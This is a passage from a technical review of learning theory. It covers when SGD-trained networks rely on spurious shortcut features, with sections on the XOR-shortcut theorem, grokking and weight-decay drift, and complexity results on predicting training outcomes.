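f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

Apart from the factor 1/p, two units are enough to compute the shortcut. Four are enough for the core rule, because each absolute value takes two:

x₃ = max(0, x₃) − max(0, −x₃)

2y = |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|

Each unit starts with input weights w that have norm θ and point in a random direction, and an output weight a that is +θ or −θ. SGD then trains both layers on the logistic loss, without weight decay, using m newly drawn examples at every step.

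### Why the shortcut has a head start

The average of yx₃ is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so at q = 0.1 the shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.8. The average of yx₁ is the average of −x₂, which is zero, so x₁ has zero correlation with the label. The same is true of x₂, because yx₂ = −x₁.

While the weights are small, every example pushes the output towards its label with equal strength. Only the half of the examples on which a hidden unit is active change that unit's weights. Its weight on the third input, w₃, therefore changes at the rate a(½ − q), where one unit of time is 1/η steps.

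The push towards XOR is much weaker. Take a unit with a positive output weight, and let s be the size of its input weights along the direction (1, −1) in the first two inputs. Examples with (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1) push s up. Examples with (−1, 1) have the same label and push s down by the same amount. The two pushes cancel unless the unit is active on one kind of example and inactive on the other, which happens only when the rest of w·x is close to zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for the growth rate of s is

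(√2/4) |a| Pr(|rest of w·x| ≤ √2 s)

At the start, s is typically about θ/√d. With 100 inputs, the probability is then about 0.11, so s grows at the rate 0.04|a|. If q = 0.1, w₃ changes at the rate 0.4|a|, which gives the shortcut a tenfold advantage. This advantage grows in proportion to √d, so with 10,000 inputs it would be a hundredfold.

The parameter norm does not explain this advantage. Ignoring the factor 1/p, the two-unit shortcut needs a squared norm of 4 to reach a margin of 1 on the majority examples, and the four-unit XOR rule needs about 5.7. The ratio of these two values is the same for every d.

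### The theorem

Theorem 3.2 concerns large d and sets these conditions, where C is a large constant:

| Quantity | Condition | Main use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Width p | Above log⁵ d and below d^C | Units with positive and negative output weights contribute almost equally |
| Start scale θ | Above d^(−C/2) and below 1/log^(5C) d | The output stays near zero at first |
| Batch size m | Above d log⁶(d)/θ² | The random error in each gradient stays small |
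| Step size η | Above log(d)/d^C and below 1/log³ d | Each unit's output weight stays about as large as its input weights |
| Minority share q | Below 1/log d | The shortcut keeps growing in the last phase |

"Above" and "below" mean that the ratio of the larger side to the smaller grows without limit as d grows. Under these conditions, the guarantee described earlier holds. As d grows, accuracy at step T tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples, with a probability that also tends to 1. T is of order log(d)/η if θ is a power of 1/d, and of order log(d)/(η log log d) if θ is a power of 1/log d.

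*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proved that the same kind of network can learn XOR by itself from about d examples, times a power of log d. If η and θ are both powers of 1/log d, LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has trained on that many examples by step T, up to powers of log d. With a much smaller θ, the batches are far larger, so the network trains on far more data but still does not learn XOR.

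The number of steps weakens the comparison. Learning XOR alone takes on the order of log(d)/η steps, because s has to grow by a factor of about √d. When θ is a power of 1/log d, T is shorter by a factor of log log d, so for very large d the network would probably not have learned XOR by step T even without the shortcut. When θ is much smaller, T is of the same order as log(d)/η, but LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge that the small initialization itself slows the learning of XOR. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that the network learns the shortcut first than that the shortcut stops it from learning XOR.

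### From a random start to relying on the shortcut

The proof divides training into three phases. In Phase Ia, w₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. About half the units start with the wrong sign, but w₃ is small and moves quickly. With d = 100, q = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a typical w₃ of the wrong sign reaches zero in about five steps.

In Phase Ib, w₃ grows exponentially. The conservation law for ReLU units keeps ‖w‖² − a² near its initial value of zero when steps are small, so |a| stays close to ‖w‖. As w₃ grows, |a| grows too, which makes w₃ grow faster. After about log log(d)/η steps, w₃ is larger than the unit's other weights by a power of log d, and the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every input. The weights are still tiny, so the loss has hardly fallen. This part of the proof works for any fixed q below ½.

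LaBonte and Muthukumar describe XOR as growing slowly in Phase I but not yet suppressed. Their formula for s suggests that suppression begins earlier than this. Once |w₃| is well above θ, x₃ decides whether the unit is active, and the rest of w·x is rarely close to zero. For a rough estimate, we can treat the coin-flip inputs' contribution to w·x as Gaussian with a fixed size of θ and assume that the output stays near zero. Combining the growth rates of s and w₃ then shows that s can grow by a total factor of only

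e^(1/(1 − 2q))

however large w₃ becomes. At q = 0.1 this is about 3.5, far less than √d for large d. At q = 0.4 it is about 150, so with 100 inputs XOR could catch up before the shortcut takes over the unit.

Phase II starts when the network already follows the shortcut, and it takes up most of the training time. Majority examples now have a margin close to some value γ, and minority examples have a margin close to −γ. With ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), each majority example pushes w₃ up with a force proportional to 1 − ψ(γ), and each minority example pushes it down with a force proportional to ψ(γ). Weighting these by their shares gives w₃ a growth rate of

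(1 − q)(1 − ψ(γ)) − qψ(γ) = 1 − q − ψ(γ)

At q = 0.1 the rate falls from 0.4 at γ = 0 to 0.02 at γ = 2, and it reaches zero at γ = ln((1 − q)/q) ≈ 2.2.

This is the step that requires q to vanish. In the proof, w₃ must keep growing until γ is of order log log d. By then 1 − ψ(γ) is only about 1/log d, so q must be even smaller.

Meanwhile, the network learns XOR slowly because the majority examples have large margins and so contribute little gradient, and because x₃ controls which units are active. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that s grows by at most a power of log d during Phase II. So s remains smaller than θ by nearly a factor of √d, while w₃ grows to about √(log log d).

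### When the minority share stays constant

LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with different values of q. One set used networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, trained with a batch size of 5,000, a step size of 0.05 and an initialization scale of 0.01. For small q, the shortcut dominated. For larger q, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. In similar runs with 50 hidden units and a larger q, the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly.

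The network kept the shortcut after it learned XOR. Some units had a large XOR component and a small w₃, and others had the reverse. Qiu, Kuang and Goel had already reported in *Complexity Matters* (2024) that separate groups of units represent the two features, and that the shortcut remains after the network has fully learned the core feature. They also found that the two learning phases sometimes overlap, which is a problem for methods that identify minority examples by the mistakes a network makes early in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that such methods should wait at least until the end of Phase I, because earlier mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut.

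The paper attributes the late learning of XOR to w₃ overshooting the point where its growth rate is zero, then falling and so suppressing XOR less. But the paper's equation does not produce an overshoot at a step size of 0.05. With q = 0.1, each step near that point removes about 2% of the remaining distance, so w₃ levels off. Learning XOR may instead cause w₃ to fall. As some units learn XOR, the margins on majority examples rise and those examples push w₃ up less strongly, while the minority examples still push it down. An appendix derives this effect in a simplified model.

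In that model, a single unit contains both features. Once the shortcut has reached its resting point, the XOR component grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

If the step size is 0.05 and the XOR component starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps at q = 0.1 and about 1,700 steps at q = 0.01. The time is finite for any fixed q between 0 and ½, so the reliance on the shortcut in the theorem may also be temporary.

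This calculation is weak evidence because LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that XOR grows as fast as their upper bound allows, and an upper bound cannot show that it grows at all. The model also puts both features in one unit, whereas different units learned them in the simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar present the model as an idealised case and leave the full proof for constant q open.

### How much of the general question the theorem answers

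The theorem specifies everything a claim about accessibility needs, namely the data, architecture, optimiser, starting distribution, number of steps and probability of failure. It shows that a network can come to rely on a shortcut from an ordinary random start without weight decay, and it does not assume that training reaches the shortcut. The proof also shows that the network follows the shortcut throughout Phase II, not only at step T.

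Training reaches a shortcut predictor but not a shortcut interpolant, because the predictor gets nearly all the minority examples wrong, so its error is about q. No shortcut interpolant exists in this setting. Every combination of inputs can appear in a new batch, including those where x₃ is wrong, so a network that fits all possible examples must follow the XOR rule. We therefore can't infer from the theorem whether a network trained on a fixed data set would memorise the exceptions or learn the core feature.

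It does give a version of (A5) with a tolerance. Because q shrinks as d grows, the loss at step T falls below any fixed ε₀ for large enough d. The loss falls because minority examples become rare, not because the network fits them. If q is fixed, Phase I still leads to a network that follows the shortcut, but its error stays near q.

Some of the theorem's conditions are probably needed only for the proof. If we ignore unknown constants and set d = 100 and θ = 0.01, the theorem requires more than 2,000 hidden units, a step size below 0.01 and batches of more than 9 billion examples. Yet the shortcut still dominated at small q in one set of simulations with the same d and θ, which used 10 hidden units, a step size of 0.05 and batches of 5,000. The restriction to inputs of ±1 also seems to be needed only for the proof. LaBonte and Muthukumar need it for their exact gradient formulas, but x₁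 and x₂ would also each be uncorrelated with the label if the inputs were Gaussian and the label were the sign of −x₁x₂.

Large batches and small steps may also matter because they weaken SGD's protection against shortcuts. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (2026) proves for linear models that SGD reduces reliance on shortcuts, more so with smaller batches and larger steps. It reports the same effect in deep networks, while full-batch gradient descent lacks this benefit and may increase the reliance. LaBonte and Muthukumar's conditions make SGD behave almost like gradient descent on the whole distribution, where this protection should be weakest. Their simulations also used large batches of 5,000 examples, so they do not test small ones.

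Other assumptions are essential to the result:

- **No single input reveals the core rule.** If x₁ and x₂ each had an average of 0.5, each would have a covariance of −0.375 with the label. The shortcut might still lead, but its advantage would no longer grow with √d.
- **The shortcut is linear.** If the shortcut were also a product of two inputs, it would lose its head start. The core rule would then have the stronger gradient, because it is always right and the shortcut is right only a share 1 − q of the time.
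- **Minority examples are very rare.** Phase I doesn't need this, but the proof that the network keeps relying on the shortcut until step T does. For the bordered photographs, q is 0.05 and 1/log d is about 0.12. A condition that only describes what happens as d grows cannot say whether 0.05 is small enough.

LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the proof to be difficult to extend to three or more layers, or to training that reuses data. Reusing data is the more important gap for (A5), because it allows the network to memorise minority examples and can make rules like XOR easier to find. The theorem does not establish whether the network would memorise those examples or find the rule first.

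## Whether training stays at a shortcut once it gets there

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that a network relying on a shortcut at step T can later learn the XOR rule, so showing that training reaches a shortcut and showing that it stays there require separate proofs. Most theorems about leaving a solution concern training with weak weight decay, and the best-studied case is grokking, the delayed generalisation seen earlier in modular addition.

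### Fast fitting, then a slow drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient flow on the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². This is half the penalty used earlier, so weight decay alone shrinks the weights at rate λ. They prove that training splits into two phases as λ approaches zero. Over any fixed length of time, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay, which leads to a particular interpolant. Over times of order 1/λ, the weights drift along the set of interpolants in whichever direction within that set reduces the norm fastest.

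If weight decay is weak enough, training first reaches the same solution it would reach without decay. The decay affects how long the network stays there and where it goes next, but not whether that solution is a shortcut.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a similar result by a different argument. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the loss and the penalty. If training starts from an interpolant, the loss can never exceed the initial penalty, which is tiny when λ is tiny, so the weights stay close to the interpolants. Close to that set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, so weight decay moves the weights along it. Musat illustrates this with a model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. Its weights slide along the interpolants, as those of the earlier two-weight model did. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights first move to about (0, 2) under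 the loss gradient. Weight decay then moves them to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

Musat also simulated the slow phase by itself for addition modulo 37. At every step, the simulation changed the first layer and set the second layer to fit the training sums exactly. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, with the training loss at zero throughout.

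Both theorems require a smooth network, infinitely small steps and a vanishing λ. Boursier and colleagues also assume that the relevant minima form a smooth surface and that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. The assumption of bounded weights rules out cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly. Musat covers only squared error. Neither theorem implies that test error falls during the drift.

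### A large start and a sharp switch

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) covers both classification and regression with smooth, homogeneous networks. Training starts from a fixed weight vector multiplied by a large scale α, and the vector is chosen so that the network outputs zero on every input. The weight decay λ shrinks as a power of 1/α.

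They prove that the network behaves like a kernel predictor until shortly before time (log α)/λ. For classification, that predictor is the maximum-margin linear classifier on the gradients of the network's output at the start of training. For regression, it is the least-norm fit on those gradients. At some time shortly after (log α)/λ, the weights come close to a KKT point of the problem of fitting the data with the smallest parameter norm. "Shortly" means within any fixed fraction of (log α)/λ, so the switch is sharp on that scale. The theorem does not guarantee that the KKT point is the global minimum.

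The early phase lasts as long as the weights are large. During this phase, the weights stay close to αe^(−λt) times the original vector. Because the network is homogeneous, large weights amplify the effect of any change in their direction, so a tiny change is enough to fit the data and the network acts like its linear approximation. Weight decay removes this amplification when αe^(−λt) falls to about 1. Between 10% and 90% of the way to the switch, the norm falls from about α^0.9 to α^0.1, but the classifier barely changes. A falling norm is therefore poor evidence that a network is leaving its first solution.

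In the diagonal networks described earlier, weight decay shrinks every u and v at the same rate. With squared error and weak decay, the network at time t is therefore close to the endpoint that training without decay would reach from a starting scale of αe^(−λt). This scale shrinks over time, so a single run passes from the least-ℓ2 solution towards the least-ℓ1 solution.

For the earlier classifier with private noise coordinates and 50 minority examples, that path leads away from the shortcut. Training from a large initialization reaches a shortcut interpolant, as (A5) requires, and weight decay later removes the shortcut.

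Lyu and colleagues observed a similar switch in a diagonal network with 100,000 inputs, three of which determined the label. The network quickly fitted its 256 training examples but generalised poorly, and much later its test accuracy rose to 100%.

### How the drift can stall or make things worse

The drift stops at any point where no small move along the interpolants reduces the norm. Boursier and colleagues prove that if the drift converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, training stays near that minimum forever for small enough λ, even if another solution has a much lower norm.

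A two-feature model shows how this can trap a network at a shortcut. The shortcut feature has size 1, the core feature has size 2, the target is 1, and each weight is written as wᵢ = uᵢ³. The squared parameter norm is 1 when the network uses only the shortcut and 0.63 when it uses only the core feature, so the shortcut has the larger norm, as Truong and Truong assume. Between these two solutions, the squared norm peaks at 1.08, where the core feature supplies 20% of the output. If the core feature supplies less than this when the drift begins, weight decay removes it and the network ends up using only the shortcut. With wᵢ = uᵢ², the squared norm falls steadily as the core feature's share of the output rises, so any positive core weight grows until it supplies the whole output.

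The drift also cannot jump between disconnected pieces of the set of interpolants. If training reaches a piece that contains no structured solution, weak decay will not lead it to one.

Weight decay can turn a structured solution into a shortcut. Suppose a diagonal network with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² is trained on data with a shortcut feature of size 2 and nine separate core features of size 1, all of which agree with the label. From a starting scale of 1, the network first reaches a solution that gets 69% of its output from the core features, so it still gives the right answer when the shortcut is reversed. Weight decay then makes it drift towards the least-ℓ1 solution, which uses only the shortcut because that is the largest single feature. From about time 2.1/λ, the network gives the wrong answer when the shortcut is reversed, and by time 6.9/λ the shortcut supplies more than 99% of the output.

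Lyu and colleagues produced this kind of decline in an experiment and called it misgrokking. They generated 32 examples from two classes with a wide ℓ2 margin between them, in a direction that did not favour a small ℓ1 norm. A diagonal network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the chance level.

Even the global minimum of the norm need not be a good solution. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, study tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. A network is trained on some of the cells and must fill in the rest. For addition tables of finite abelian groups, which include modular addition, they prove that even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches perfect accuracy as the table grows. But for a random table of this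 kind, no method given only the training cells can reliably achieve high accuracy on the rest.

In experiments with 97 symbols, all 30 runs generalised on addition tables with shuffled rows, columns and symbols. The 24 runs on random tables fitted the training cells but got less than 0.14% of the other cells right, compared with about 1% for guessing. Norm minimisation helps only if the solutions with the smallest norm follow the intended rule.

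### Whether the norm has to fall

In May 2026 the group that posed (A5) revised its account of grokking. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient for delayed generalisation, because the weights must also change direction. This addresses a gap in the original delay law, which equated a smaller norm with a structured solution.

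They measure the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation, defined as the first step with at least 99% training accuracy. Their theorem assumes that the network's output is nearly linear in the weights between memorisation and generalisation. Leaving out small error terms, the angle must reach

arcsin(M / (G√V))

Here V is the squared norm at memorisation, G is the largest norm of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and M is the change in margin needed to correct enough test examples. Moving sideways by √V times the sine of the angle changes an output by at most G times that distance, so a small turn cannot correct enough mistakes.

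They estimated M/G from runs on addition modulo 89 and predicted a threshold of 47.2° for addition modulo 97, where the observed angle was 47.8°. The two tasks are nearly the same size, so assuming the same angle for both would probably have worked almost as well. Across 12 settings, the threshold averaged 52.8° with a standard deviation of 7.9°. A linear approximation is also unlikely to remain accurate while the weights turn by nearly 50°.

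Their interventions provide more direct evidence. All three baseline runs generalised. In three other runs they froze the norm at memorisation, and in three more they removed weight decay at that point. None of these six runs generalised, and their weights turned by only about 12°. When they instead multiplied the weights by 0.9 once, all three runs still generalised.

These results do not establish that the network would have stayed at the memorising solution forever. A month later, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm at chosen values after memorisation and trained for longer. They first measured the norm at which unconstrained networks reached 90% test accuracy, then rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at a fixed multiple of it. The networks generalised at every norm in this table, but took much longer at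 higher ones:

| Held norm, relative to an unconstrained run | Median steps, two-layer network | Median steps, attention model without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

At 1.3 times the reference norm, none of the two-layer networks generalised within 20,000 steps, but most had done so by 30,000. Stopping at 20,000 steps would have made it look as if a high norm prevents generalisation. In the May experiments, the frozen norm was about 2.3 times the norm at which the baseline runs generalised, so the six failures may have been very long delays.

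The June experiments also help separate weight decay from its effect on the norm. Weight decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels this, so any change in the weights' direction must come from the loss gradient. A network can leave a memorising solution even if its norm stops falling. Changing the norm once and then letting it vary freely had little effect on the delay, because training soon brought the norm back. In an attention model with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect.

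Other penalties can produce the same delay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a network on addition modulo 97 with an ℓ1 penalty in place of weight decay. It memorised the training sums and generalised later, even though its Euclidean norm increased. They proved that, after the network has fitted the data, the time needed to reduce a penalty scales inversely with the product of the step size and the penalty's strength. They also found that deep linear networks could generalise late with no explicit penalty.

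The choice of penalty can determine whether the late phase helps. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of norms for sparse linear regression that combine ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For every norm in the family, the least-norm solution fits the training data exactly. In the limit of many more features than examples, moving the mixture across a threshold changes that solution from one that recovers the true weights exactly to one no more accurate than setting all the weights to zero. Predicting whether training will leave a shortcut therefore requires knowing which norm the method reduces, as well as which solution has the smaller Euclidean norm.

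### Leaving a shortcut when the data are imbalanced

In most grokking experiments, the solution that training visits first is memorisation. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied a planted shortcut instead. They trained small transformers to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even, using the parity of the largest integer as the shortcut. They then tested the networks on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. A run succeeded if it classified all of these correctly at any evaluation during 15,000 epochs. With 30 runs per setting, the success rates were:

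| Minority share q | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 77% |

At q = 0.1, networks of both sizes first used the shortcut, with accuracy near zero on the test sequences. The one-layer networks kept using it. Of the 30 two-layer networks, 23 later learned the sum rule, some after a few hundred epochs and others after more than 10,000.

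Chou and Hoang attribute the recovery to shortcut saturation. The gradient from majority examples fades, which causes gradient starvation but also gives the minority examples more influence. At q = 0.1, the minority gradient at the end of training was 16.8 times as large as the majority gradient in the two-layer networks, but it was also 8.8 times as large in the one-layer networks that never recovered.

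We would expect a ratio near 9 from a network that has settled at the shortcut. There are nine majority examples for every minority example, so if the gradients are averages over each group, a ratio of 9 makes the two groups' total pushes equal. In the one-layer networks those pushes also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, so they nearly cancelled. At q = 0.3 the measured ratio was 2.4, again close to the balancing value of 2.3. A large minority gradient therefore does not show that a network is about to leave the shortcut. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

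Imbalance may also help by changing the task. At q = 0.5, the largest integer's parity carries no information, and the network must learn how all five parities combine. At q = 0.1, the other four integers have an even sum 90% of the time. Learning the shortcut would then be a step towards the full rule, because the network would only have to learn how those four parities combine, which is probably easier.

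A second layer did not help on every task. In one task, the networks had to predict the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut was the largest integer's remainder. The best one-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs, and the best two-layer setting succeeded in 27%.

Stronger weight decay made the recovery less stable. When Chou and Hoang raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks still reached perfect accuracy at q = 0.1, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly following the shortcut. The shortcut may need smaller weights than the sum rule, but Chou and Hoang did not compare the norms of the two solutions.

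### Why the final model is not enough

The final networks alone would give a misleading history of these runs. The 15 that fell back would seem never to have found the rule, and those that kept it would seem never to have followed the shortcut. The diagonal network with nine core features could also be misread, because it reaches a structured solution before ending at a shortcut. A shortcut in the final model is therefore not evidence for (A5), and its absence is not evidence against it.

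A test of (A5) has to follow training from the start, with frequent early evaluations. Chou and Hoang evaluated their networks only every 100 epochs. At q = 0.1, the one-layer networks were already almost perfect on majority examples at the first evaluation, so the evaluations don't show how the networks reached that accuracy.

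## Why a general condition has not been found

Researchers can tell whether one network reached a shortcut by following its training closely. A general condition would predict this before training, from the data, the architecture, the optimiser and the distribution of starting weights. Each of the obvious approaches to finding such a condition fails in at least one case that researchers have worked out exactly. Most of these cases use data or starting weights built for the purpose, which limits what they rule out.

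### No exact score, even for one ReLU unit

The simplest condition would use a score for each setting of the weights, such as its norm, where training always ends at the lowest-scoring solution that fits the training data exactly. One could then predict whether training reaches a shortcut by comparing the lowest-scoring shortcut solution with the lowest-scoring structured one, without training a model. Such a score exists for linear regression initialized at zero and for the diagonal networks that Woodworth and colleagues studied.

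Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove that for a single ReLU unit, no function of the weights that gradient flow always minimises among interpolants can favour one non-zero interpolant over another. The unit outputs max(0, w·x), and gradient flow on squared error starts from w = 0, with the convention that the ReLU has a positive slope at zero. If every interpolant that gradient flow converges to has the lowest value of some function R(w) among all interpolants, then R is constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0.

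The proof begins with three training examples, where γ is a number we can choose:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples fix w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third only requires w₂ + w₃ to be zero or negative, so w₃ can be anything up to 1. The least-norm interpolant is (5, −1, 0), but training usually does not reach it. At the start, the first two examples push w₂ above zero, which makes the unit active on the third example, and that example pushes w₃ below zero. When w₂ later falls, the unit becomes inactive on the third example and w₃ stops changing. The final value of w₃ is near −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5, while for γ = 0 it never moves.

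The points (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.04) are interpolants for both γ = 0 and γ = 1, and training reaches the first in one case and the second in the other. R must therefore be equal at the two points. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole training path, and scaling the targets scales it. So R has the same value at any w and at every point reached from w by a perpendicular step about 0.8% as long as w. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point in this way, so R depends only on length. Each perpendicular step also lengthens the vector slightly, so R has the same value at a series of ever greater lengths. Vardi and Shamir extend this to all lengths using the fact that R never falls below its value at w anywhere along the line of such a step.

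The theorem rules out an exact score, but the ℓ2 norm is still a good approximate score here. Even for γ = 5, the norm at the end of training is less than 0.1% above the minimum. More generally, Vardi and Shamir prove that if gradient flow from zero converges to an interpolant, that interpolant's norm is at most twice the minimum. This holds because, for a single unit whose activation function never decreases, gradient flow never gets farther from any interpolant.

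But a factor of two is too loose to identify a shortcut. In the earlier problem, where the shortcut has size 2, the core feature has size 1 and the target is 1, some interpolants within the bound get 89% of their output from the core feature and others get none.

Vardi and Shamir reach a similar conclusion when the unit also has a trainable output weight. In that case, a score can express only the balance between the two layers that the conservation law imposes. This result depends on an assumption about where training ends, which they support only with simulations. They leave open whether a score could work if it also depended on the training data. If it could depend on the data in any way, the idea would be trivial, because one could assign a score of 0 to the point where training ends and 1 to every other point.

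### A problem in which every norm grows without limit

A norm can also fail by far more than a factor of two. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) trains a deep linear network, which is a product of two or more matrices, to fill in a 2-by-2 table. The top-left entry is missing, the bottom-right entry is 0 and the other two are 1. The known entries are the training examples and the missing one is the test example. Minimizing any norm limits the size of the missing entry, and minimizing the most common matrix norms makes it exactly 0.

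The product matrix W has determinant w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁. If neighbouring layers start out balanced, the determinant never changes sign under gradient flow. If it starts positive, w₁₁w₂₂ must stay above w₁₂w₂₁. As the network fits the training entries, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so the absolute value of w₁₁ has to grow without limit.

When half the summed squared error is 0.00005, every training entry is within 0.01 of its target, and w₁₁ is at least 98 in absolute value. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of W goes to infinity. Razin and Cohen show that the determinant starts positive with probability one half for a wide range of random initializations, however small the initial weights are. They prove that the loss converges to zero for two layers that start at a multiple of the identity matrix, and they rely on experiments for other cases.

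The divergence depends on the bottom-right entry being exactly 0. Every interpolant then has a determinant of −1, so training that starts with a positive determinant cannot reach any of them at finite weights. If the entry is 0.1 instead, interpolants with a positive determinant exist, but they all have w₁₁ > 10. The norm then stays finite but is still far from the minimum.

Razin and Cohen suggest that training lowers the rank of the matrix W instead. As w₁₁ grows, W gets closer to a matrix of rank one. They found the same tendency in experiments with tensor factorisations, which correspond to a type of non-linear network. Rank could replace the norm as a score for some architectures, but it would predict a shortcut only where the shortcut solution has the lower rank. There is also no agreed definition of rank for a network such as ResNet-18.

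### Predicting a long training run

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019) prove in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast procedure can predict where training goes in every case, even if it doesn't use a score. They study gradient descent on one example at a time, cycling through the training set in a fixed order. Given the data, the order and a start at zero, the task is to say whether the first weight ever becomes positive. This task is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no fast general solution.

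The proof uses training to simulate a logic circuit. A weight of +1 stands for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for a value not yet computed. Short sequences of training examples copy a value from one weight to another, clear a weight, or compute NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true. NAND is enough to build any logic circuit. One pass through the training set evaluates the circuit once and copies its output back to its input. The first weight turns positive only if the circuit, applied repeatedly, eventually produces a chosen string of bits. Deciding whether it ever produces that string is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

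The construction works for linear classifiers with the hinge loss and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Chatziafratis and colleagues note that a small change turns the question into whether the norm of the weights ever passes a threshold. Passing such a threshold is half of Truong and Truong's test for having reached the shortcut (Definition 2.4).

This behaviour requires both the data and their order to be designed for it, and random shuffling would disrupt it. The runs must also be extremely long. A circuit with 50 input bits can pass through about 10¹⁵ states before it repeats, and each state takes a full pass through the data. If training is limited to T steps, anyone can find the outcome for a given start by running those T steps. The theorem does not show whether predicting the outcome of a run of practical length could take less computation than that.

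Even in the hard cases, the weights of a linear classifier trained with weight decay approach a single point that one can calculate. Only the small movements around that point are hard to predict, so one could still work out whether the classifier ends up relying mainly on a shortcut.

Finding any point where gradient descent would stop is a different task from predicting a particular run. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) analyses this task on a bounded region, allowing any method of finding the point. It proves that the task is complete for a class called PPAD ∩ PLS, even for a function of only two variables on a square. Researchers believe that this class also contains hard problems. But the hardness result applies only at exponentially fine precision. At ordinary precision, gradient descent itself finds a stopping point in polynomial time.

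An algorithm's path can be hard to predict even when a solution is easy to find. Fearnley and colleagues illustrate this with linear programming. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for it, can follow paths that encode any PSPACE computation, yet other algorithms solve the same problems quickly.

It can also be hard to tell whether a good solution exists. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a two-layer ReLU network to the lowest possible loss is NP-hard even when each input has only two numbers. For networks with sine activations, *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether suitable weights exist. These results matter less for shortcuts, because the networks in question usually have more weights than they need. By Cooper's theorem, a wide enough network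 can fit any labels on distinct inputs.

More recent work attributes the difficulty for ReLU networks to the number of steps. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, consider exact arithmetic on numbers with finitely many digits. If the units of a deep network compute a non-linear polynomial, such as the square of their input, computing even the sign of one gradient entry is intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions. Squaring can double the number of digits, so 40 layers of squaring can turn a two-bit number into one with more than a trillion bits. In a ReLU network, one exact gradient step takes polynomial time. Rounding every unit's output to a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, also makes a single step easy for other activations.

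### SGD as a general-purpose learner

A general condition must take into account the details of the network, not only the data and the optimiser. This follows from a theorem that Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. If some efficient algorithm can solve a learning problem with yes-or-no labels from a moderate number of examples, then there is a network of moderate size, with specially chosen starting weights, that SGD trains to almost the same accuracy in a moderate number of steps. The starting weights do not depend on the function that the network has to learn. The network carries out the algorithm as SGD updates its weights.

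In a dataset like LaBonte and Muthukumar's, each example might have 100 inputs, with the label equal to the XOR of two of them and a third input that usually matches the label. One efficient algorithm finds the single input that best matches the labels, which is the shortcut. Another tries all 4,950 pairs and finds the XOR rule. By Abbe and Sandon's theorem, SGD can imitate either algorithm, given the right network and initial weights. Because the data and the optimiser are the same in both cases, a condition based only on them cannot predict which feature the network will use.

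The theorem depends on training with one example at a time. For gradient descent with m fresh examples per step and random noise of size σ added to the weights, Abbe and Sandon prove that the accuracy is at most

½ + (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^(1/4)

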